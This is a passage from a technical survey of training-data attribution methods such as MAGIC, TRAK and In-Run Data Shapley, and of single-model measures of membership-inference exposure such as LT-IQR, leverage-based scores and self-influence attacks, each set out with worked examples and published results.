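TRAK was also tested against averages, using the linear datamodeling score with 100 random halves of the training data and five models trained on each half. It did about as well as a method that trains thousands of models, with less than a hundredth of the computation. According to *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), TRAK's approximations can rank training points in the wrong order, but it can still separate points with a large influence from those with a small one.

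### The limit on predicting single runs

Ilyas and Engstrom begin by splitting the error of any attribution method into two parts. For a given training set, averaged over seeds:

Mean squared error = (prediction − average output)² + variance of the output between seeds

A better method can reduce the first part. The second part is the same for every method that does not know the seed.

If seeds matter much more than the data, this variance sets a low ceiling on how well predictions can match single runs. Suppose that changing the training subset gives the average output a variance of 0.01, and that seeds add a variance of 0.09. A method that predicted every average perfectly would still do badly:

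Correlation with single runs = √(0.01 / (0.01 + 0.09)) = 0.32

Averaging five runs per subset would raise the ceiling to 0.60, and raising it to 0.96 would take about 100.

The ceiling is even lower when researchers remove less data. Vary and colleagues measured the seed-to-data ratio of 3.43 on CIFAR-10 using subsets that left out half of the data. If the effects of examples add up, leaving out a random 1 per cent causes about a twenty-fifth as much variance as leaving out half. Seeds would then cause about 87 times as much variance as the data, and a perfect predictor of averages would have a correlation of about 0.11 with single runs.

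Ilyas and Engstrom eliminate the variance between seeds by fixing the initial weights, the order of the data and all other random choices. Each training set then leads to exactly one model, so perfect prediction is possible in principle. They call this single-model attribution. An engineer can use it to find which records changed a particular model's behaviour, whereas TRAK predicts what a newly trained model would do on average.

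### Differentiating through the training run

MAGIC gives each training example a weight that multiplies its loss during training. A weight of 1 means that the example is in the data, and a weight of 0 means that it is not. The influence of an example is the rate at which the model's output changes with its weight, measured at the weights of the actual run. To predict the output after removing some examples, MAGIC subtracts their influences:

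Predicted output = actual output − sum of the influences of the removed examples

Ordinary influence functions estimate these rates from the finished model. MAGIC calculates them exactly, by working backwards through the training run.

1. Train the model and save enough intermediate states to reconstruct every training step.
2. Choose an output, such as the loss on one test picture, and calculate how it would respond to a small change in each final parameter.
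3. Go back to the last training step. Calculate how the weight of each example in that step's batch affected the output through that update.
4. Calculate how the output would respond to a small change in the parameters as they were before the update. Then go back one more step and repeat until the start of training.
5. Add up each example's effects over all the steps that used it.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues ran unrolled differentiation forwards, which tracks the effect of one training example on all the parameters. Running it backwards gives the influence of every training example on one output in a single pass.

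A model with one parameter can show how this works. The parameter starts at 0 and is also the model's output. Each training step moves it halfway towards a target, which is 2 for example A and 4 for example B. If the model trains on A and then B, the parameter goes from 0 to 1 to 2.5.

MAGIC works backwards through training. B moved the parameter by 1.5 and nothing happened afterwards, so B's influence is 1.5. A moved it by 1, but the later move halfway towards B's target halved that difference, so A's influence is 0.5. MAGIC therefore predicts an output of 2 without A and 1 without B, and retraining gives exactly these values. Without either example, the parameter stays at 0, but MAGIC predicts 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 because adding the two influences ignores that A's effect depends on whether B comes after it.

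The order matters too. If the model trains on B first, the parameter moves to 2, which is already A's target, so A changes nothing. A's influence is 0.5 in one run and 0 in the other, so the average of 0.25 is wrong for both.

### How well the predictions matched

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random subsets of the training data, retraining with the same random choices, and comparing the predicted and actual losses on test examples. With 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 removed, the correlation for ResNet-9, a small image classifier, was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on about 300,000 instructions and answers, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

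MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size. The predictions from TRAK and from EK-FAC, a widely used version of influence functions, were so far off in size that the researchers had to rescale them to fit on the same graph. MAGIC became less accurate as the share of data removed rose to 20 per cent. The example of A and B would lead us to expect this, because the more points are removed together, the more their combined effect can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

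Other researchers have confirmed the result for language models. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) tests a separate implementation of MAGIC on GPT-2, an early language model, after fine-tuning it on Wikipedia text. Across 400 retrained models, MAGIC's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the actual losses. EK-FAC reached 0.26, and SOURCE, which approximates the backward calculation from a few saved checkpoints, reached 0.39.

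The result for image classifiers looks somewhat weaker in a later study. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), Chen, Golubovic, Ilyas and colleagues trained ResNet-9 with ten seeds and calculated MAGIC's scores separately for each run. The average correlation was 0.91 with 1 per cent of the data removed and 0.78 with 5 per cent. For a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories, it was above 0.99 in both cases. The classifiers started from random weights, while the language model started from the same pretrained checkpoint in every run, which probably made its response to the data easier to predict.

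### Whether the comparison with TRAK and EK-FAC is fair

TRAK is designed to predict averages, so testing it on single runs puts it at a disadvantage. The size of the disadvantage is hard to know, because the ceiling of 0.32 in the earlier example assumed a new seed for every run, whereas MAGIC's tests retrained every model with the same seed as the original. Vary and colleagues point out, about a similar experiment, that part of a seed's effect is the same for every subset when the seed is fixed, so it cancels out of the correlation. Only the part that varies between subsets lowers the ceiling.

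Suppose seeds contribute a variance of 0.09, with 0.08 from shifts that are the same for every subset and 0.01 from differences between seeds in how the data affects the model. Within one seed, a perfect predictor of averages would have a correlation of √(0.01 / 0.02) = 0.71. The ceiling could be anywhere from 0.32 to 1, depending on how the 0.09 divides. A correlation of 0.25 could therefore mean that TRAK estimates the averages badly, or that the averages are a poor guide to this run. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could train many models with different seeds on each subset and compare the resulting averages with each single run.

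For language models, poor estimates appear to explain much of the gap. Vary and colleagues tested EK-FAC on the task that suits it, predicting outputs averaged over five seeds. Even when EK-FAC's scores were averaged over ten models, the correlation was only 0.46 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. Seeds had little effect in that experiment, so a perfect method could have reached about 0.96. However, these tests removed half of the data, and the effect of that is harder to predict than the effect of removing 1 per cent. For image classifiers trained from random weights, seeds matter much more, and it is less clear how much of the gap poor estimates explain.

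Ilyas and Engstrom argue that their task is harder than predicting the average across runs, because anyone who could predict every run perfectly could average those predictions to predict the average perfectly, but could not recover each run from the average. This is true, but the averaging would require a separate MAGIC calculation for every seed.

### Smooth training

MAGIC works only if the output changes roughly in proportion to small changes in the examples' weights. Otherwise, a linear estimate can't reliably predict the effect of reducing a weight to zero. Ilyas and Engstrom call training that meets this condition smooth, and note that many standard training procedures don't meet it.

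Researchers can usually find a smooth version of a procedure, though this can take work. For the language models, Ilyas and Engstrom added a small constant to a formula in Adam, the most common optimiser, to stop the calculated influences from becoming enormous. They also found that training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point is often enough to make the procedure smooth, but the scores then leave out any effect that examples had during those steps.

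A hospital that has already trained a model in the usual way may therefore be unable to use MAGIC on it. The hospital could train a smooth version on the same data, but the scores would describe the new model, which might depend on different records.

### The cost of one score per output

For each output, MAGIC takes three to five times as long as training the model. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, this is about 15 minutes on one GPU. TRAK and EK-FAC take 20 to 100 times as long as training for the first output, but very little extra time for further ones. MAGIC is therefore faster for a few dozen outputs at most. Measuring how each of the 50,000 training pictures affected the model's prediction for that same picture would require 50,000 MAGIC calculations and take about 17 months on one GPU.

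Training only a small set of added parameters reduces the resources needed, and Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC this way on a model with 7 billion parameters. They also offer a faster backward pass that avoids most of the repeated computation by saving more intermediate states. For a run of 10,000 steps, it would save on the order of 100 states instead of about 13.

Chen and colleagues' SPELL method reduces the number of backward passes by combining outputs. A single pass can start from any weighted sum of outputs, such as the total loss on several test pictures, and gives the same weighted sum of the influences on those outputs. SPELL uses a chosen series of these sums to estimate the influences on each output separately. It also needs one forward pass for each backward pass. The table compares SPELL's correlations for 500 test examples with MAGIC's.

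| Model and data removed | MAGIC, 500 backward passes | SPELL, 100 passes | SPELL, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 1% | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Image classifier, 5% | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Language model, 1% | 0.995 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Language model, 5% | 0.996 | 0.55 | 0.39 |

With a tenth of the passes, SPELL kept a little over a third of MAGIC's correlation. This was still better than using the 50 passes on 50 individual pictures and estimating the rest from those, which gave a correlation of 0.22 for the image classifier with 1 per cent removed. A related method, MAGE, recovers the largest influences more accurately but predicts the results of retraining less well.

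*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) presents a different method, with a mathematical guarantee on its error. After some preparation during training, it can predict what the model would output if any chosen set of examples were removed from the training data. Because it uses higher-order derivatives, it does not have to assume, as MAGIC does, that the effects of removing examples add up. Halving the permitted error roughly quadruples the time and storage needed. The guarantee depends on an assumption about training that Gunn calls stability, and the evidence that real training satisfies it comes from a few experiments on a tiny language model.

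### Data Shapley values from one run

Wang and colleagues' In-Run Data Shapley also describes one training run, but it divides credit for each training step's reduction in the loss on a chosen validation example among the examples in that step's batch, then adds up each example's credit over the run. The Shapley values for a step are calculated from how updates using only some of the batch would have changed that loss, with each update starting from the parameters the actual run had reached.

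Each update is small, so there is a simple approximation for an example z in the batch:

Credit for z in one step ≈ learning rate × (gradient of the loss on z · gradient of the loss on the validation example)

The dot between the gradients means multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. The credit is positive when training on z moves the parameters in a direction that also lowers the validation loss. A more exact version corrects for the other examples in the batch, so that identical copies in one batch share the credit. On GPT-2, the error in the estimated change in loss at each step was below 10 per cent for the simple version and below 4 per cent for the corrected one. The simple version added almost nothing to the training time, while the corrected one roughly doubled it.

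The example with A and B shows how this differs from MAGIC. Suppose that a higher final parameter means better performance.

| Order of training | Example | In-run credit | Change if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | A | 1 | 0.5 |
| A, then B | B | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B, then A | A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then A | B | 2 | 1 |

When A comes first, it moves the parameter by 1 and gets a credit of 1. But without A, B would have moved the parameter by 2 instead of 1.5, making up for half of A's missing contribution. In-Run Data Shapley does not account for this because it never follows the run without A. Wang and colleagues describe their total as the change in loss if only part of the data had been used, but this description is accurate only for each step on its own.

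In-run credits have the advantage of adding up to the total improvement, which is 2.5 for one order and 2 for the other. They would suit the firm that wants to share its income among film reviewers according to how much each review contributed to the model it sells. An engineer who wants to know how the model would have behaved without a review needs a score like MAGIC's.

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on part of The Pile and found that about 16 per cent of the texts had negative scores. When they removed these texts and retrained, the model needed about 25 per cent fewer steps to reach the same test loss. This is good evidence that the scores can identify unhelpful data, but weaker evidence that they are specific to one model, because the benefit appeared in a new training run.

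The scores also ranked related training texts highly when the validation example was not a copy of them. In one case, Wang and colleagues took a Wikipedia passage about a musician from the training data and used a short story on a similar topic as the validation example. Across such cases, the original passage ranked about 142nd on average out of roughly 320,000 training texts with these scores, compared with 292nd with influence functions and about 20,900th when texts were ranked by shared words.

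Because the method keeps a running total, it can also show when an example helped, which a score calculated only from the finished model cannot. For a validation text about mathematics, the value of general web pages was positive at the very start of training, then negative, and later close to zero.

One drawback is that the validation examples must be available before training starts, as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) also points out. An engineer who notices a strange prediction after training can only approximate the credits, and only if checkpoints were saved. *Traceprop* (2026) describes a method that compresses and stores each example's gradients during training, so that researchers can look up influences afterwards without another pass through the data.

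The original formula also applies only to plain gradient descent. Most language models are trained with Adam, which bases each update on earlier gradients as well as the current one. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) derives a version for Adam that replaces the training example's gradient with the example's contribution to Adam's update.

### Records of the run and single memorised examples

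Calculating these scores requires the training data, the order of the batches, and either access to the run itself or enough saved states to repeat it. An outside attacker normally has none of this. A patient cannot use MAGIC to find out whether a hospital's model was trained on her record, and the hospital can simply check its training files. The hospital could use the scores to study which records most affected its model. Quirke and colleagues note that even for models with public weights, the checkpoints from the original training are often missing, so methods such as MAGIC can be used only on later fine-tuning.

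The published correlations also mainly measure how well the scores predict the effect of removing groups of pictures. Chen and colleagues used 300 random subsets, each missing 1 per cent of the data, so any one picture was missing from only about three of them. A badly wrong score for one memorised picture would therefore hardly change the overall correlation.

Two other experiments come closer to testing individual examples. In one, Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on text about biology and used MAGIC to find the tokens that most improved its answers on a biosecurity test. Removing the 10 per cent of tokens with the highest scores raised the loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10 per cent. This shows that the highest-scoring tokens mattered, but the experiment still measured only their combined effect.

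*dattri-LLM* (2026), which presents a software library for attribution, uses a more direct test. It repeats the same training run with one sequence removed at a time, then compares the attribution scores of 50 sequences with the measured changes in loss on other texts. A membership attack instead depends on an example's effect on the prediction for that same example.

That effect may be especially hard to predict for a memorised example. Suppose that a model's loss on a mislabelled picture is 4 × e^(−4w), where w is the picture's weight in training. With a weight of 1, the loss is about 0.07, and the model fits the picture so well that a slightly lower weight makes little difference. Extending the slope at that point to a weight of 0 predicts a loss of about 0.37, but the true loss without the picture is 4. MAGIC would calculate the slope correctly and still underestimate the effect of removing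 the picture by a factor of more than ten. Tests on random groups and held-out examples would not reveal this error, so researchers have to test separately whether an example's influence on itself can identify memorised data.

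## Finding exposed examples from a single trained model

A thorough audit with LiRA takes hundreds of shadow models, which few organisations can afford to train for a large model. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of exposure in a single trained model or in the records of its training. Some of these methods find highly exposed examples with almost no extra computation. But the usual tests measure how well a method predicts an example's average exposure, not whether it finds what this particular model has memorised.

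### Losses recorded during training

A low final loss can mean that a picture is easy or that the model has memorised it. Pollock and colleagues use earlier losses to tell these cases apart. The loss on an easy picture drops within a few epochs (passes through the data), while the loss on an unusual one stays high for longer. They call their score the loss trace interquartile range, or LT-IQR:

1. After every epoch, record the model's loss on each training example.
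2. Sort each example's losses, and find the values a quarter and three-quarters of the way up.
3. Subtract the lower value from the higher one, and rank the examples by the result.

Suppose training lasts 100 epochs. If the loss on a picture is near 0 from epoch 10 onwards, the picture's score is near 0. If the loss stays at 2 until epoch 60 and then falls to 0, the score is 2. A picture that the model never fits, with a loss of 2 throughout, also has a score of 0.

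Pollock and colleagues again checked the ranking against the examples LiRA flagged for the same model. CINIC-10 is a larger dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Flagged among all training pictures | Among the 1% with the highest final loss | Among the top 1% by LT-IQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 21% | 92% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24% | 27% | 97% |
| CINIC-10 | 13% | 30% | 94% |

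The exact formula matters little. Ranking pictures by their average loss over all epochs gave 91, 96 and 96 per cent. Recording the losses added at most about 20 per cent to the training time. An attack with only two shadow models can do as well, though. Pollock and colleagues also counted a picture as correct if any of three strong attacks identified it. By that measure, 93 per cent of LT-IQR's top 250 pictures on CIFAR-10 were correct, compared with 96 per cent for the RMIA attack with two shadow models.

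LT-IQR ranks examples but gives no threshold for deciding how many are exposed. On CIFAR-10, the top tenth of the ranking contained 61 per cent of the flagged pictures, and the top fifth contained 86 per cent. A late fall in a picture's loss doesn't prove that training on that picture caused the fall, because the model may have learned from similar pictures. Lesci and colleagues' method is designed to correct for this, but LT-IQR is not.

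### Why position matters as well as loss

LT-IQR needs records that an organisation may not have kept. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, by Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé, uses only the finished model and its training data. They start from linear regression, where they can calculate how much training on an example lowers its own loss.

The calculation depends on the example's leverage, h, which is how far the model's prediction for an example moves when the example's own label rises by 1. An example far from the others has high leverage because few of them constrain the model there. In linear regression:

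Error on an example after training with it = (1 − h) × error after training without it

Suppose a model predicts y as a slope times x, with squared error as the loss. Four records at x = 1 and y = 1 give it a slope of 1. Adding either record R, at x = 1 and y = 3, or record S, at x = 4 and y = 6, raises the slope to 1.4, but the effect on the added record's own loss is very different in the two cases.

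| | Record R | Record S |
|---|---|---|
| Loss without training on it | 4 | 4 |
| Leverage | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Loss after training on it | 2.56 | 0.16 |
| Fall in loss | 1.44 | 3.84 |

Someone who ranked the records by final loss would put R first, although training on S lowers its loss far more.

Dorseuil and colleagues then treat the other records as random draws from a normal distribution. With n records and p inputs, the leading term is:

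Expected fall in loss ≈ 2 × (error of the true relationship on the example)² × (distance from the centre of the data)² / (n − p)

Training on an example lowers its loss more when the example is unusual, meaning far from the rest of the data relative to the data's spread, and when it is hard to predict. These two factors multiply, so the most exposed examples are both unusual and hard to predict. The fall in loss also shrinks as the dataset grows. In large samples, these two properties, together with the noise level, n and p, determine how well the best attack that sees only the loss can do.

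### A score from the last layer

The last layer of most neural networks is also linear. Dorseuil and colleagues treat the numbers entering that layer as the example's inputs and ignore any effect of the example on earlier layers. For a classifier with two classes, one version of their score is:

Exposure score = (1 − p) / p × h / (1 − h)

Here p is the model's confidence in the correct label and h is leverage adapted to classifiers. A matrix formula extends the score to more classes. Scoring a CIFAR-10 model took about 30 seconds, while training 200 shadow models took 13 hours.

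The score is an approximation that is less accurate at high leverage. The corresponding formula for linear regression, 2 × (final error)² × h / (1 − h), gives 1.28 for both R and S, so it doesn't distinguish them. Most examples in a large dataset have low leverage, but the most exposed ones may not.

To test the score, Dorseuil and colleagues measured how often LiRA was right about each example over 200 shadow models. They then checked what share of the most exposed 1 per cent of examples were in the top 5 per cent by each one-model score. A random ranking would place 5 per cent of them there. The gradient norm in the table is the overall size of the example's gradient.

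| Data and model | Final loss | Gradient norm | Last-layer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 54% | 37% | 63% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 24% | 12% | 37% |
| Blood cell images, pretrained network | 74% | 82% | 90% |
| California house prices, small network | 52% | 23% | 75% |
| Film reviews, fine-tuned language model | 28% | 5% | 29% |
| Film reviews, only the last layer trained | 11% | 7% | 8% |
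| 100 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 | 22% | 19% | 18% |

The last-layer score beat the loss in seven of the eight main comparisons, which exclude the ImageNet test. In two of those seven, the lead was at most one percentage point, well within the variation between target models. Using the whole network instead of the last layer took more than two hours per CIFAR-10 model and found fewer of the most exposed pictures.

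The ImageNet result may show a more basic limit. Some of those models fitted up to 99 per cent of their training pictures, and leverage ranked the pictures in almost the same order as the loss did. When a model has fitted an example almost perfectly, (1 − p) / p is close to 0, so the score can be low for the examples that the model has memorised best.

### Low self-influence as a sign of membership

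Cohen and Giryes, in *Membership Inference Attack Using Self Influence Functions*, used a closely related score to test membership. For an example with gradient g and a model with Hessian (curvature matrix) H:

Self-influence = −g · H⁻¹g

Apart from the sign and a scale factor, this is the whole-network version of one of Dorseuil and colleagues' scores. They rank training examples and treat a large value as a sign of exposure. But Cohen and Giryes compare members with non-members and treat a value near 0 as a sign of membership, because training on an example usually shrinks its gradient.

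The two linear records show how both can be reasonable. On the scale used for the last-layer formula, the size of R's self-influence is 1.0 if the model trained on R and 2 if it did not. For S, the values are 0.3 and 32. A threshold of 1.5 would separate members from non-members for both records, with much more room for error on S, the more exposed record.

The attack predicts that an example was in the training set if its self-influence falls within a chosen range and the model classifies it correctly. To set the range, the attacker needs the model's parameters and gradients, and some examples already known to be in or outside the training set. Cohen and Giryes used thousands of known examples but report only slightly worse results with ten. The table compares the attack's accuracy on models trained on 25,000 pictures with that of an attack that used only the models' outputs. Tiny ImageNet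 has 200 classes of small photographs.

| Dataset | Members correct | Non-members correct | Average | Average, output-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 55% | 78% | 79% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 90% | 95% | 93% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100% | 93% | 96% | 98% |

These results confirm that an attribution score can detect membership when it uses the target model, which the scores in Mesana and colleagues' experiment did not.

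The attack is less useful than its average accuracy suggests. On CIFAR-10 it flagged 45 per cent of non-members as members, so if one candidate in a hundred were a member, only about one in 45 flagged examples would be a member. The models were also badly overfitted. The Tiny ImageNet model misclassified 75 per cent of non-members, and the attack labels all of these as non-members without using their self-influence. Cohen and Giryes did not compare their attack with LiRA or report how many members it caught at a low false positive rate.

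Researchers have disagreed about whether access to parameters should help at all. In *White-box vs Black-box*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) concluded that the best attack needs only the loss, under some assumptions about the distribution of trained parameters. In *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) showed that the best attack does need the parameters when a model is trained with stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. But that result concerns the best possible attack. In Cohen and Giryes' experiments with their largest training sets, the output-only attack was slightly better than the one that used parameters on two of the three datasets.

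### Members that barely affect the model

Some members are hard to find even with shadow models. *Optimizing membership inference attacks against low self-influence samples by distilled shadow models* (Xu and Tan, 2025) defines self-influence differently, as the target model's log-odds on an example minus the average log-odds of models trained without it. If the offline version of LiRA uses the same standard deviation for every example, its score rises with this difference, so members with low self-influence get low scores.

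This kind of self-influence uses the target model's output, so it can differ between models trained on the same example. In the earlier case of one record and two target models, models trained without the record had average log-odds of 2. The self-influence was therefore 3.5 for the target with log-odds of 5.5 and 0.5 for the target with log-odds of 2.5.

Xu and Tan replaced LiRA's statistical test with a small neural network that also uses shadow models' losses. On CIFAR-10, the network gave 98.5 per cent of members a score above 0.6, whereas LiRA's test gave 31.1 per cent a score below that level. Higher scores for members help only if non-members' scores do not rise as well. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the network caught 20.4 per cent of members and LiRA caught 19.2 per cent, so both missed about four-fifths.

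Xu and Tan used up to 32 shadow models to estimate how a model would treat each example without training on it. Cohen and Giryes had no such estimate, so their attack cannot reliably distinguish an easy training example from an equally easy example outside the training set.

### Replacing the second model in the déjà vu test

A baseline need not come from another model of the same kind. In *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently*, Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues study image models that learn without labels to turn pictures into lists of numbers, called representations. To test whether such a model has memorised which object appeared in a training picture, they try to predict the object from the model's representation of the background alone.

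An object may be predictable from its background only because the two often appear together, as basketballs and basketball courts do. The original déjà vu test therefore uses two models trained on separate halves of the data. It counts a picture in the first half as memorised if the object can be predicted from the first model's representation of the background but not from the second model's.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues replace the second model with a simpler classifier that predicts the object directly from the background. One version is an ordinary image network. Another detects items in the background, such as a stove, and combines the probabilities of the objects that usually appear with them. They trained these classifiers on 300,000 ImageNet pictures and measured memorisation on 300,000 others, so the classifiers could not have memorised the pictures in the test.

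The one-model and two-model tests found similar overall amounts of memorisation but were much less consistent on individual pictures. The reference models agreed on only about 40 per cent of pictures when predicting objects from backgrounds, and agreement was about as low among the second models from the original test. Whether a particular picture is judged to be memorised therefore depends heavily on the choice of reference, whichever test is used.

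The new test needs no second model of the same kind, so it works on publicly available models trained on all of ImageNet. These models memorised less than versions trained on 300,000 pictures, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger training set.

The déjà vu test also differs from the memorisation score in that it measures whether the model reveals more than general patterns in the data would, rather than what would change if one picture were removed. The test can therefore detect a memorised picture whose near-duplicates keep its memorisation score low.

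### Average exposure as the yardstick

The studies used different evidence to judge their scores.

| Study | Score calculated from | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Pollock and colleagues, main test | Losses from one training run | LiRA's flags on the same model |
| Pollock and colleagues, repeated test | Losses from one training run | LiRA's flags on up to ten models with different seeds |
| Dorseuil and colleagues | One finished model | LiRA's success rate over 200 models |
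| Cohen and Giryes | One finished model | True membership in that model's training data |
| Kokhlikyan and colleagues | One finished model | Results of the two-model test |

Dorseuil and colleagues say their score is meant to measure exposure across training runs. They call vulnerability for a single model "ill-defined" because one example and one model give only one attack outcome. A success rate can't be estimated from one outcome. But an example's effect on one model is still well defined, and their test does not measure it.

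In one of their experiments, they scored examples that the target models had not trained on, and these scores were better at finding the most exposed examples. On CIFAR-10, the share found rose from 63 to 79 per cent for the last-layer score and from 54 to 75 per cent for the plain loss. A model can't have memorised a picture that it never trained on, so a score can do well on this test without detecting any memorisation. Training on a hard picture lowers its loss, which hides some of the evidence that it is hard.

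Pollock and colleagues mainly tested LT-IQR against one model, but it did slightly better against several. Of its top 250 pictures, 92 per cent counted as vulnerable in the one model and 96 per cent in at least half of the models with different seeds. In total, about 2,400 pictures counted as vulnerable by the first measure and about 2,550 by the second, so the second test was not much easier.

The same change raised the figure for final loss from 21 to 38 per cent. One likely reason is that a hard picture has a high loss in a model that failed to fit it, so LiRA is less likely to flag it there, although it may do so in other models. Pollock and colleagues also found that some of the pictures LiRA ranked lowest had fairly high LT-IQR scores. They suggest that LiRA may have confidently misclassified these pictures as non-members.

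Even the 92 per cent doesn't show that LT-IQR detects anything specific to one model. LT-IQR's published precision and recall imply that LiRA flagged the same 1,070 or so pictures in every repeated model. Someone who knew only which pictures these were could list any 250 of them and be 100 per cent correct for each model. LiRA's flags are also an imperfect standard for single pictures. Jälkö and colleagues show that using one threshold for all examples does not give each example the same false positive rate, so LiRA may often flag some pictures even in models that never trained on them.

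A better test would use the pictures that LiRA flags in some models but not in others. For each of these pictures, researchers could calculate a one-model score for every model trained on it and check whether the score is higher in the models where the picture is more exposed. A score that measures only average exposure would fail this test, even if it ranked the pictures well overall.

An auditor could also use a one-model score to choose which effects to measure directly. The auditor could repeat the training run 250 times with the same seed, each time leaving out a different one of LT-IQR's top 250 pictures. That is about as many runs as the 256 shadow models in Pollock and colleagues' LiRA audit, and at the speed they report, it would take about six days on one GPU. The auditor would learn how much each of those pictures affected this model, but nothing about the pictures that the score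 had ranked too low.
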